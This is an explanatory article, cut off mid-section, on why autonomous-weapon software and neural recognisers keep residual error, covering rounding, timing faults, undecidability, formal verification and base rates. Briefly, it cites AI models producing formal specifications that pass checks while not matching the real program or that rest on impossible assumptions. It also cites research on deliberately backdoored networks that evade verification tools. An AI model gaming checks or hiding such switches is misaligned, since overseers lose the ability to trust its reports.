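# Nondeterminism and uncertainty in algorithms, and the reliability of autonomous weapons

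## What determinism, uncertainty and reliability mean

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Its software takes in measurements from radar, cameras or other sensors, works out what they probably show, and triggers the weapon if the result meets conditions that people set earlier. How far a commander can rely on the weapon therefore depends largely on its software, whose reliability is harder to establish than it looks. Some programs give different outputs on different runs with the same input, while others give consistent outputs that are wrong in circumstances their designers did not foresee.

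The definition above follows the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), and other governments and campaigners use different ones. Under the U.S. definition, whether a weapon is autonomous depends on who chooses the target. If an operator has chosen it, or has chosen a specific group such as one particular flight of aircraft, the weapon is only semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its steering. Old and simple machines can therefore count as autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli drone of the early 1990s that finds and destroys enemy radars. The label depends as much on how people use a weapon as on how they built it. The same article describes newer drones that could carry out a whole attack alone, but whose users reportedly insist on approving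 each strike.

### The engagement chain

Warships and military bases have long had weapons of this kind to defend against missiles. A missile that skims the sea at just under the speed of sound comes over a ship's radar horizon roughly 25 kilometres out and arrives less than a minute and a half later, perhaps with several others. Crews can therefore switch some air-defence systems to an automatic mode, in which they fire without waiting for anyone to approve the target. An operator watches and can stop the system. The U.S. Department of Defense calls such a weapon "operator-supervised" and still counts it as autonomous.

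Between the first radar echo and the explosion lies the engagement chain. On a ship it runs roughly as follows:

1. The radar sends out pulses, and software picks out the echoes that stand clear of waves, rain and birds.
2. Tracking software links the echoes from successive sweeps into one moving object and estimates its speed and course.
3. Recognition software compares the object's height, speed and heading with stored descriptions, checks whether it answers the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer, and attaches a label such as "anti-ship missile".
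4. If there are several threats, the system ranks them by how soon each would hit.
5. The system fires if the label, distance and direction meet the criteria that the crew entered beforehand.
6. The gun or interceptor hits or misses, and the fragments and stray rounds land somewhere.

Other weapons take these steps in a different order; a drone with a camera may recognise an object before tracking it. In every case, each step uses the previous step's output. If the tracking software merges two aircraft into one, the recognition software analyses an object that does not exist, and later steps do not correct the mistake unless the designers built in a check.

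The chain can let a missile through, or it can hit something that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. The second error is called an unintended engagement, and the American definition includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war and the commander's intent allow. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. A system that never fires will avoid hitting an airliner but leave the ship undefended, so the Department asks for an "acceptable" level of unintended engagements rather than the lowest possible one.

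### Deterministic, predictable, reliable, correct

A program is deterministic if the same input and internal state (whatever it has stored from earlier) always produce the same output. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, trace the idea to the meaning of single instructions. "Add one to x" has one possible result, provided nothing else in memory changes meanwhile. When a program is a sequence of such instructions, its starting state and inputs determine its end state.

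Real installations must meet further conditions to be deterministic. The hardware must have no intermittent faults. The software must have no race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. A fault of that kind killed patients treated with the Therac-25 radiation machine. Nothing connected to the system may have a changing state of its own, which rules out even a clock, and an air-defence system contains many clocks, data links and live radar returns. When such conditions fail, the result may be nondeterminism, which is variation in output between runs with the same user-controlled input.

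Predictability is how well people can say in advance what a system will do in a given situation. A deterministic system may still be unpredictable, as Ladkin and colleagues show with a short program. It sets x to 0.534, replaces x with λ(1 − x²) − 1 a very large number of times, then prints 1 if x is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. With λ at 2, a small difference in the starting value doubles, on average, at each step, so a difference of one part in ten billion grows to the full range of x after about 33 steps. The program prints the same digit on every run, but nobody can tell which digit by inspecting the formula. Because computers round their numbers, the digit may also differ from the one exact arithmetic would give.

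The predictability of a weapon is a matter of degree. In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, a statement to the United Nations talks on such weapons, Wallach (2016) called a weapon predictable if it behaves as anticipated within the limits of the tasks it was designed for. He added that nothing short of a law of physics is absolutely predictable.

Reliability is the probability that a system does what is required, for a stated time or number of uses, under stated conditions. Correctness is stricter and does not involve probability. A correct program gives the right output for every input that its specification covers.

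A small example shows how the four differ. Suppose a program takes a date and returns the next day's. It holds a table of month lengths, with 28 for February, and moves to the first of the next month when it reaches the end of the current one. Given 28 February 2020, it returns 1 March on every run, when the correct answer is 29 February. The program is deterministic, and anyone who has read the table can predict the mistake, but it is incorrect. Its reliability depends on how it is used. It is right for 1,460 of the 1,461 dates in a four-year cycle, always right for a business that opens only in summer, and always wrong on 28 February in leap years. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a 2015 thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, a contributor pointed out that if a program succeeds on at least one input and fails on at least one other, changing the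 mix of inputs can put its reliability anywhere between 0% and 100%.

A program that meets its specification can still be dangerous, because the specification may be wrong. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it does what its users need. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, describe the Airbus A320 that ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw in 1993. Its spoilers and thrust reversers deployed late, partly because a requirement allowed them to deploy only once both main landing-gear struts carried weight. The software met that requirement. An air-defence program could similarly shoot down a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder by correctly following a rule to fire on anything that descends fast and does not answer the radio query.

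### Whether repeatable software can fail at random

It sounds odd to say that a program has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure if it always gives the same output for the same input. Nick Tudor, a British consultant on safety-critical software, made this objection in the 2015 thread. He argued that "software reliability" makes no sense because the randomness is in the environment, not the software.

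Engineers call software failures "systematic" because an input that triggers a fault once will trigger it every time until someone repairs the fault. *Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) accepts this description of the mechanism, but gives the standard explanation of why the sequence of failures a user experiences over time is still uncertain. Nobody knows which inputs will arrive, or which untried inputs would cause a failure, since anyone who knew of a failure-causing input would fix the fault.

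The argument fits in one line of mathematics. Let F be the set of inputs on which the program fails, and D(i) the probability that the next input is i. The probability of failure on the next use is then

p = Σ D(i), summed over all i in F.

The code determines F, and the environment determines D. For the date program, F contains one day in 1,461, so p is about 0.07% if every date is equally likely. This is a real probability even though the program contains no randomness. In the thread, Littlewood (2015) suggested to Tudor, as a compromise, that they could speak of the reliability of a "(software, environment) pair".

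Seven years later Tudor and Dewi Daniels made a better objection. Most calculations of software reliability treat successive runs as a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with the same chance of success, like coin tosses. Daniels and Tudor argued that software seldom behaves like that. A program with a 16-bit counter may work 65,535 times and fail the next time, when the counter wraps round to zero. A program that cannot handle 29 February, if started on 1 March 2016, will run for 35,040 hours without a fault and then fail on 29 February 2020. Running a million copies for an hour each does not show how one copy will behave in its second hour. Daniels and Tudor preferred formal methods, meaning mathematical proof that the code meets its specification, backed by testing. They pointed to nearly 30 years of airline service in which no one had traced the loss of a passenger jet to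 software that failed to implement its requirements.

Replies appeared within months. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, answered that an engineer must first define a trial. If the computer clears its memory before each trial, the counter starts from zero and the result no longer depends on earlier runs. Ladkin also argued that the date in the leap-year case is an input, and that no statistical model justifies confidence about an input the tests never included. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, called the leap-year case a textbook sampling mistake. They also gave an example of successful statistical testing. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency had to fail no more than once in a thousand demands, and testing eventually showed with high confidence that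 it met this target. They noted that the appeal to 30 years of safe flying was also a statistical argument, though a loose one.

The statisticians are right that deterministic software can have a probability of failure, and p defines that probability exactly. The objectors' examples still matter because they show how easily a good test record misleads when D changes. At Sizewell, emergencies are rare and engineers understand them well, whereas an opponent helps determine D for a ship's air-defence system. The U.S. Department of Defense lists jamming, decoys and spoofing among its causes of failure, and an enemy who discovers an input in F will send it again. A weapon's reliability figure is therefore useful only within an operating envelope, the stated conditions in which the system has been shown to work and its use is permitted.

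If every ship in a fleet carries the same faulty date program, every ship fails on the same morning. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several components or weapons fail together and spare copies give no protection.

Neither side thought testing could demonstrate the most extreme targets, such as one failure in a billion hours, before a system enters service. Littlewood and Strigini accept good development practice and varied forms of checking as evidence alongside test results. Safety engineers combine such evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

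### Chance and ignorance

The two reasons for uncertainty about failures, unknown future inputs and unknown faults, differ in kind. Statisticians call uncertainty aleatory when it comes from chance in the world and epistemic when it comes from ignorance. Littlewood held that aleatory uncertainty is inevitable in software failure, and that engineers may reduce it but cannot eliminate it. Epistemic uncertainty concerns how much confidence anyone should have in a claim about the system.

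Ladkin and colleagues illustrate ignorance with a jar of sweets. The number of orange ones is already fixed, so a player who bets on it is betting on a fact, and counting the sweets would end the uncertainty. They also point out that someone who filmed the release of a die and had a fast enough computer could calculate which face would land uppermost, even though the throw looks like pure chance. The border between chance and ignorance therefore depends partly on what an observer can measure.

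More data reduces ignorance, but it does not make a system less likely to fail. Suppose an air-defence system fails in one engagement out of a hundred, but the navy doesn't know this. After ten trials, the navy could not tell a failure rate of one in ten from one in a thousand. Ten thousand representative trials would put the estimate close to 1%, but the next engagement would still have a one-in-a-hundred chance of going wrong. To lower that chance, engineers have to repair a fault or fit a better radar, or commanders have to restrict where they use the system. Trials also teach people only about similar conditions, just as using the date program in summer would not show how it behaves in February. Residual uncertainty is the doubt about a system's output that remains after design, testing and correction, and it usually includes both ignorance and chance.

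### How a learned component produces a label and a score

Many newer weapons recognise objects with a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training data and not from written rules. This part is usually a neural network. It receives an image as a grid of numbers, with one or more for the brightness of each point. The network multiplies these numbers by stored weights, adds up the products, replaces negative sums with zero (in the most common design), and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. After many layers, the network produces one number for each label the designers provided. Suppose these are 4 for "missile", 2 for "aircraft" and 1 for "bird". A last step, the softmax, raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each number and divides each result by their total, which gives 84%, 11% and 4%. The output is the label "missile" with a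 score of 84%. The weights were set during training, when a computer processed many images labelled by people and adjusted the weights a little each time to raise the score of the right label.

That 84% is the probability that the label is right only if the network is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the objects that a well-calibrated network scores at 84%, about 84% are what the label says. The arithmetic does not guarantee this for new images. The three scores must also add up to 100%, so the network divides them among missile, aircraft and bird even when the object is a weather balloon, for which it has no label.

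Designers then choose the score at which the system treats an object as a target. With a lower threshold, the system catches more missiles but has a higher false alarm rate, which is the share of non-targets that it labels as targets. If it labels 2 out of every 100 birds as missiles, its false alarm rate for birds is 2%, and a ship that sails past a large colony will get many false alarms.

All these figures hold for images like those in the tests. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a learned component was trained or tested and those in which it is used, such as fog after clear weather or a new type of missile. The date program had the same problem, since D changed and the old record no longer applied, but the fault is much harder to find in a learned component. Anyone who reads the date program's table of month lengths can see that it gives February 28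 days and ask about leap years. A network may have millions of weights, none of which stands for fog, and its engineers often learn of the weakness only when someone runs it on a foggy image.

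## Mathematical results: why software and learned components keep some error

Software keeps some error for four reasons. Computers round numbers. The order of events in and around the machine can vary, and faults can occur. No method can check every possible program. Nobody can fully write down what a learned component should do. Engineers can remove part of this error if they accept slower software, extra hardware or years of proof work, but they can only reduce the rest.

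### Rounding

A neural network computes its scores with millions of multiplications and additions, and the computer rounds nearly every result. It stores most numbers in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation, with a sign, a string of digits (the significand) and an exponent that sets the position of the binary point. Double precision, the usual format in scientific work, keeps 53 binary digits. Single precision keeps 24, and bfloat16, a format common in neural networks, keeps only 8.

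Binary floating-point numbers cannot represent even 0.1 exactly. A fraction in lowest terms has a finite binary form only if its denominator is a power of two, so one tenth repeats forever in binary (0.000110011001100...), just as one third does in decimal. Goldberg gave the 24-digit binary approximation, about 0.1000000015, in *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic* (1991). Skeel explained in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992) that a shortened binary value of 0.1 contributed to the clock error of the Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in 1991.

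Because of rounding, floating-point addition is not associative, which means that the order of additions can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰. Near 10²⁰, neighbouring double-precision numbers are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 changes nothing and subtracting 10²⁰ leaves 0. In 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰), the large numbers cancel first and the result is 0.1. The company also added the same eight numbers, whose true total is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

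The possible error of a long sum has a standard bound. Let u be the largest relative error that one rounding can cause, about 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision and 0.004 in bfloat16. When a program adds n numbers one after another, the first number goes through n − 1 roundings and the last through only one. If we ignore the tiny products of two errors, then

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ n · u · (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|).

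Adding a thousand numbers in double precision gives an error of at most about one part in ten trillion of their combined size. In bfloat16, the same formula gives a limit of about four times their combined size, which is too large to be useful. In practice, rounding errors partly cancel, so the total error usually grows with the square root of the number of terms, which would make the bfloat16 error closer to 13%. The mathematicians Nicholas Higham and Théo Mary turned this rule of thumb into a rigorous bound by treating rounding errors as random with an average of zero. *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* (Hallman, 2021) extends their bound to longer sums. The refined bound is useful up to about 52,000 terms in fp16, another 16-bit format, but only up to about 810 in bfloat16. Many chips therefore multiply in 16 bits but keep the running total in 32 bits.

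A tiny rounding difference can change a decision when two scores are nearly equal. Suppose a program labels an object "aircraft" or "missile", whichever has the higher score, and chooses "aircraft" if the scores are equal. The aircraft score is 0.6, and the missile score is the sum of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, so the label is "missile". But 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6, so the label is "aircraft".

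*Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025) shows the same effect in a simple classifier. When only the order of the additions changed, the same model mislabelled some points very close to the boundary between two labels. Running another job on the same graphics chip also changed that order, and could force a mistake on an unchanged input. An enemy would need access to a weapon's computer to do this, and it works only when the top two scores are nearly equal. If the error in each score is at most B, rounding cannot change which label scores highest once the top two exact scores differ by more than 2B.

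Engineers can remove the variation with a modest loss of speed. An industry standard already fixes the result of each basic operation to the last bit, so the variation comes mostly from the order of operations and the way a chip combines them. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a language model with a software library that adds numbers in one fixed order on every type of processor. The library also disables a shortcut in which some chips multiply and add with one rounding instead of two. The results match bit for bit on different hardware, but the calculations run somewhat slower. Thinking Machines estimated that a repeatable order adds almost no overhead for most neural-network operations, though one common training routine needs 40% more arithmetic.

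The rounding error itself remains, although higher precision can make it very small. Goldberg also described Kahan summation, a method that carries each lost remainder into the next addition, so the main part of the error bound no longer grows with n. Neither remedy helps much with the missile and the aircraft above. If two scores agree to fifteen decimal places, there is no good reason to prefer either label, and exact arithmetic would only make the program choose the same one each time. A designer can instead have the system treat near-ties as unresolved, but then a person must judge more objects.

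### Timing and faulty hardware

A race condition can do far more damage than a rounding error. Suppose two processes on a ship's computer each detect a new object and add one to the number of tracked objects, which is 3. If one process finishes before the other starts, the total becomes 5. If both read the 3 before either writes its answer, both write 4, and the total is one too low. The outcome may depend on a timing difference of a few billionths of a second, so the fault can stay hidden through thousands of tests.

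The order in which sensor readings arrive can change how many objects a tracker reports, even without a programming error of this kind. For example, a tracker might estimate that an object is at 1,000 metres, accept a reading within 100 metres of that estimate, and then move the estimate halfway towards the reading. Two sensors report 1,090 and 960 metres. If 1,090 arrives first, the tracker accepts it and moves the estimate to 1,045. It then accepts 960, which is 85 metres away, and reports one object. If 960 arrives first, the estimate moves to 980. The 1,090 reading is now 110 metres away, so the tracker rejects it, opens a second track and reports two objects.

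A milder form of race occurs in graphics chips when many cores add their results to one total. The hardware guarantees that every contribution is counted, but the order depends on which core finishes first. Thinking Machines pointed out that language models seldom use this method when they produce answers. Their results can still vary because the software may split its sums differently when it handles more requests at once. If a weapon processes all the objects in view together, the score of one boat could likewise change slightly when a second boat appears.

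Designers can remove most race conditions by letting only one process at a time change a shared number, or by running every task in a fixed time slot, but processors then spend time waiting. The tracker can hold sensor readings for a short interval and sort them by time of measurement. During a 50-millisecond wait, a missile flying at 300 metres per second travels 15 metres, which is usually acceptable. Readings delayed by more than the interval still arrive out of order, and the designer has to decide in advance whether to drop them.

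Hardware can also change a number. A particle from a cosmic-ray shower can strike a memory cell and turn a 1 into a 0. If the memory holds a distance of 25,000 metres as a whole number, losing the digit worth 16,384 turns it into 8,616, so a missile on the horizon appears to be only about a third as far away. Losing the last digit of a different number might make no practical difference. Some chips also have manufacturing defects that occasionally make them miscalculate without warning. Engineers at Google reported in 2021 that they were finding a few such processor cores per several thousand machines.

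Protection against these faults takes extra hardware. A common form of error-correcting memory stores 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data, enough to repair one flipped bit and detect two. Three computers can run the same calculation and vote, which overrules one faulty chip but triples the equipment. If the three use different types of processor, small rounding differences will make them disagree even when all are working correctly, unless the software fixes the order of operations, as Donaghy and colleagues did, or the voter ignores small differences. Redundancy makes undetected hardware errors rare but not impossible, and voting can't detect a software error when all three computers run the same faulty program, because they will all give the same wrong answer.

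### Why no method can check every program

No tool can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever do something forbidden. Suppose a checker could determine, for every program, whether it would ever issue a command to fire. To find out whether some other program, P, ever stops running, an engineer could delete any fire commands from P, add one at the end and run the checker on the result. The new program issues a fire command if and only if P stops, so the checker would determine, for every program, whether it stops, which is known to be impossible.

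Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If one could, somebody could write a program that applies the test to itself and then does the opposite of what the test predicts. Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953. Rice's theorem covers any property of what programs compute, as distinct from how their code is written, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

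The theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle a checker could go through them all, but a single kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states. Practical tools therefore return "don't know" for some programs.

Engineers can still prove things about a particular program. For example, a program might wait if its hold switch is on, and otherwise fire if the score is above 0.9. It never fires while the switch is on, because it then takes the first branch, which contains no fire command. This proof covers every possible score, whereas a test covers only the scores tried. Formal verification, which Daniels and Tudor preferred to reliability statistics, does the same for much longer programs, with a computer checking each step. But Rice's theorem means that no algorithm is certain to find the proof, so engineers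 write critical code in simple forms that make proof easier.

### What engineers have proved

The best-known success in proving software correct is seL4, a kernel, the core of an operating system that controls what every other program can reach. It has about 8,700 lines of C code. According to Tolmach and Klaus's *The proof is in the spec* (2026), the machine-checked proof establishes that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. The work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 for each line of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Another success is CompCert, a compiler that translates C into instructions a processor can run. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts CompCert's proofs at eight times the length of the compiler.

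AI has since made such work much cheaper. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, published in October 2026 by the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem, reports that the model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Developers had already tested these libraries by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned the tests into theorems and proved that the test programs would not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

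Nobody has to read 180 million lines to trust them. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that a small, verified program checks each step and rejects any invalid proof, so it does not matter if the AI sometimes writes nonsense. The expense of proof used to be a good reason to leave most of a weapon's conventional code unproved, but it is now a much weaker one.

However, these guarantees do not rule out every bug. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that they apply only to 239 starting points in the libraries and to a mathematical model of the processor and operating system. They do not cover faults between parallel processes or abnormal behaviour by real hardware, both discussed on the previous pages. A proof that a program never crashes also does not show that its answers are correct, so a recognition program that labelled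 every object "bird" could still pass.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof shows that a written description of a program meets a specification. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells formal verification, argued that it does not establish whether the description matches the real program or whether the specification captures what people want.

Both can go wrong, especially when an AI writes everything. Tolmach and Klaus cited a test in which researchers asked Claude to describe the working code of Etcd, a database. Claude returned what was essentially a textbook version of the method Etcd uses. This description passed every check but had little to do with the actual program. They also described an AI that had to translate into formal language the deliberately false step "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 45). The AI declared x to be a whole number, but no whole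 number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Any statement can be proved from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

Sometimes nobody has written down the rule a program should follow. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns programs that break such implicit rules, which rarely causes the crashes that automated tools detect. The Airbus at Warsaw had a similar problem, because its software met a requirement that did not fit the landing.

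A proof that code is correct also depends on the layers beneath that code working correctly. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of one formally verified cryptographic library, described how a bug in a lower layer made the library give wrong outputs. Bhargavan (2026), one of the library's makers, wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that developers must state precisely what they verified, against which specification and on what assumptions. A navy that buys verified software needs both the proof and this information.

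Suppose engineers prove that a ship's system fires only if the stored label is "missile", the distance is below ten kilometres and the hold switch is off. The proof excludes a large class of programming errors. The ship can still shoot at an airliner if the recognition software labels it a missile, and it can fire with the hold switch on if a broken cable makes the switch appear to be off. Engineers can add checks on the cable and write them into the specification, but each new proof assumes something about the physical world that only measurement can support.

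### Learned components have no complete specification

A wrong label is harder to rule out than a broken cable, because nobody can define "combatant" in terms of the numbers in an image as exactly as a programmer can define the next day's date. A rule that counts anyone with a rifle would include a farmer guarding livestock and miss a fighter whose weapon is in a truck. It could also include a fighter who is surrendering but still holding a rifle, whom the law forbids attacking. The right label can depend on allegiance, conduct and intention, which a camera records only in part.

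Engineers therefore replace the missing rule with examples that people have labelled. The examples give labels only for the images in the collection. A picture of 10 by 10 points, each black or white, has about 10³⁰ possible versions, so even a billion labelled examples would leave almost all of them unlabelled. The network's design and training determine how it labels the rest. It often labels them well because real images have regularities that a network can learn, but there is no written rule that could be used to prove its labels correct.

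Some error would remain even with unlimited training examples. Suppose that, from a drone's height, a man with a rifle and a man with a shovel produce the same image, and that 70% of such images show shovels. A program that has only the image does best by labeling them all "shovel", and it will be wrong 30% of the time. Statisticians call this minimum error rate the Bayes error. A larger network cannot lower it using the same images, but a better camera or a closer approach can, because each adds information.

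Mathematicians can prove narrower results about a network. The usual theorem is that the network's label for one particular image stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε. This covers faint noise, but fog or a different viewing angle usually changes many pixels by much more than ε. If the network mislabels the original image, the theorem guarantees only that the slightly altered versions get the same wrong label. Checking this property exactly is also NP-complete, so known methods can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

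Rounding weakens even this guarantee. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that verification tools analyse an ideal network with exact arithmetic, whereas a real computer runs a rounded one. They built networks with hidden switches that respond to the order or precision of the arithmetic. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Such a network behaves normally on one type of computer but can give the wrong labels on another, and every verification tool they tested failed to detect this. The researchers sabotaged these networks deliberately, so the result does not show that ordinary networks often fail this way, but a buyer should still have the network verified as it will run on the weapon's own hardware. Szász and colleagues mentioned fixed-point arithmetic as a possible way to do this. It uses a set number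 of digits after the point and keeps rounding within known limits.

Most guarantees for learned components are statistical instead. Suppose engineers test a finished network on n images, drawn independently from the same mix of conditions that it will meet in use. Wassily Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 then limits the gap between the measured error rate and the true one:

probability that the gap exceeds t ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

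With 10,000 images, the chance of a gap above 1.4 percentage points is at most 4%. The formula works for networks of any complexity and doesn't require understanding the weights.

It depends entirely on the condition about the images. Let q be the share of real situations of a kind that the test left out, e₁ the error rate in familiar situations and e₂ the rate in the omitted ones. The error rate in use is

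(1 − q)e₁ + q·e₂.

If e₁ is 2% and a tenth of real situations are new, the total error could be anywhere from 1.8% to 11.8%, because the test provides no information about e₂. More images of familiar situations do not narrow that range. Engineers can collect images of new situations if they can foresee them, or commanders can keep the weapon out of such situations if someone recognises them in time.

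### Why fixing the random seeds does not remove this error

The computer usually starts training a network with random weights and shuffles the examples, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different networks. Engineers can repeat the random choices by fixing the seed, the number from which a computer generates a sequence of random-looking numbers. Donaghy and colleagues found that fixing the seed is not enough when the hardware changes, because different chips generate different sequences from the same seed. They replaced the chips' own generators with a formula that computes each number from the seed and that number's position in the sequence. With this formula and a fixed order of additions, other people can repeat any step of the training exactly.

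Fixing the random seed makes training produce the same network every time, with the same mistakes. Suppose the network from seed 1 labels a certain foggy truck as a tank, while the network from seed 2 gets the truck right but mistakes a tractor for a tank. Fixing the seed at 1 ensures that the truck is always labelled a tank. It keeps the set F of failure-causing inputs, from the earlier formula for the probability of failure, constant but does not make it smaller. It also does not add labelled images of fog or improve the definition of a tank.

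Repeatability is still useful because it lets engineers replay a failure, find its cause and confirm that a repair works. But variation between training runs also carries information, and a fixed seed hides it. If ten networks trained with different seeds label an object differently, the label is doubtful. A weapon could carry several such networks and hold fire when their labels differ, but this would take several times the computing, and the weapon would fail to fire at more real targets. Agreement would also be weaker evidence than it seems, because networks trained on the same fog-free images may all make the same mistake in fog.

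## Probability calculations: how errors combine, and what testing can prove

A weapon combines many sensors and programs, so its reliability depends on how their errors combine. Engineers often assume that the errors are independent, meaning that knowing one has happened does not change the probability of another. This assumption simplifies the arithmetic, but it can make a pair of safety devices look a hundred times more reliable than it is.

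### How measurement errors spread

When a program calculates a result y from measurements x₁, x₂, … xₙ, each measurement has a typical error (a standard deviation) of σ₁, σ₂ and so on. If the errors are small and independent, the typical error σ of the result follows from

σ² ≈ (∂y/∂x₁)²σ₁² + (∂y/∂x₂)²σ₂² + … + (∂y/∂xₙ)²σₙ².

Each ∂y/∂x is a sensitivity, meaning how much the result changes when that measurement changes by one unit. The formula is first-order because it treats the calculation as a straight line near the measured values.

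For example, a radar with a typical error of 10 metres might measure a missile's distance as 6,300 metres and, one second later, as 6,000. The software subtracts to get a speed of 300 metres per second, then divides 6,000 by 300 to predict an impact in 20 seconds. The subtraction combines two errors of 10 metres, so the speed is uncertain by √(10² + 10²), or 14 metres per second. That error of nearly 5% makes the predicted time uncertain by 0.94 seconds, while the error in the distance itself adds only 0.03 seconds. Waiting ten seconds between readings would cut the speed error to 1.4 metres per second, but the missile would come 3,000 metres closer in that time.

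The formula gives a total of 0.94 seconds, but the correct figure is 0.97. The second radar reading is used to calculate both the distance and the speed, so their errors are not independent, and a full calculation needs an extra term for each pair of related errors. The correction is small here, but it can be very large when engineers calculate how likely backup systems are to fail.

The formula also fails at a yes-or-no decision, which a measurement error can reverse just as a rounding error can. If the system fires only at missiles less than 20 seconds away, it will wrongly fire at one that is 20.5 seconds away when it underestimates the time by more than half a second. If the errors follow a bell curve with a typical size of 0.97 seconds, this happens in about 30% of cases. For the later steps of the chain, engineers therefore calculate with the probabilities of right and wrong decisions.

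### Multiplying the steps of an engagement

Suppose that separate tests give a success rate of 95% for detecting a missile, 95% for tracking it, 98% for labelling it, 98% for deciding to fire and 97% for hitting it. The figures are only illustrative. If the steps are independent, the probability that all five succeed is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.84.

About one missile in six gets through, although no step fails more than once in twenty. Each of the five steps would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time for the system to stop 99% of missiles.

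If the steps do not fail independently, the success rate can be anywhere from 83% to 95%. It is 83% if no two steps ever fail on the same missile, because the overall failure rate is then the sum of the steps' failure rates, 17%. It is 95%, the success rate of the least reliable steps, if the failures all fall on the same missiles, such as those that arrive in heavy rain. Assuming independence is therefore close to assuming the worst case for a chain in which every step must work. However, a system that averages 95% could work every time in clear weather and still fail every time in heavy rain.

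This range holds only if each step performs as well in the chain as it did in its own test. A tracker tested on clean detections may do worse with the imperfect ones from the real detector. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for AI agents, which carry out a series of actions towards a goal. The variation measured for a single output changes when each output becomes the next input. Testing the whole chain together avoids the problem, but it costs more and makes it harder to tell which step failed.

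### Rare targets and false alarms

The 84% applies only to real missiles. How often a weapon selects the wrong object also depends on how many harmless objects it sees.

Suppose a drone flies over 1,000 objects, of which 10 are lawful targets. It detects 95% of targets and has a false alarm rate of 1%. On average it selects 9.5 of the 10 targets and 9.9 of the 990 other objects, so about 49% of its selections are lawful targets. At a false alarm rate of 3%, it selects an average of 29.7 of the other objects, and that share falls to about 24%.

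If π is the share of objects that are targets, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then Bayes' theorem gives

share of selections that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

The same drone can be trustworthy in one place and dangerous in another because π changes. With a detection rate of 95%, the results are:

| Targets per 1,000 objects | Selections right at 1% false alarms | Selections right at 3% false alarms |
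|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99% | 97% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |
| 10 | 49% | 24% |
| 1 | 9% | 3% |

Better detection hardly helps when targets are rare. Even if the drone found all 10 targets, only half of its selections would be right. To raise the share to 95%, its makers would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.05%, or one harmless object in 2,000. Commanders could instead restrict the drone to places with few harmless objects, such as a closed military zone.

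A second sensor could check each selection. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first's, they jointly select about 9 targets and 0.1 other objects, so 99% of these selections are correct. If it makes exactly the same errors as the first, the figure stays at 49%.

### Shared causes of failure

According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the nuclear industry led the work on common-cause failures, and its first guideline dates from 1975. A shared power supply, a hot room or the same maintenance mistake can disable two channels at once. The technical notes *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) cite the North American blackout of 2003, in which backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones because they were too similar.

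A common way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model. It assigns a fraction β of each channel's failures to causes that disable every channel, and assumes that the rest strike one channel at a time. If each channel fails with probability p, the probability that two channels fail together is about

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

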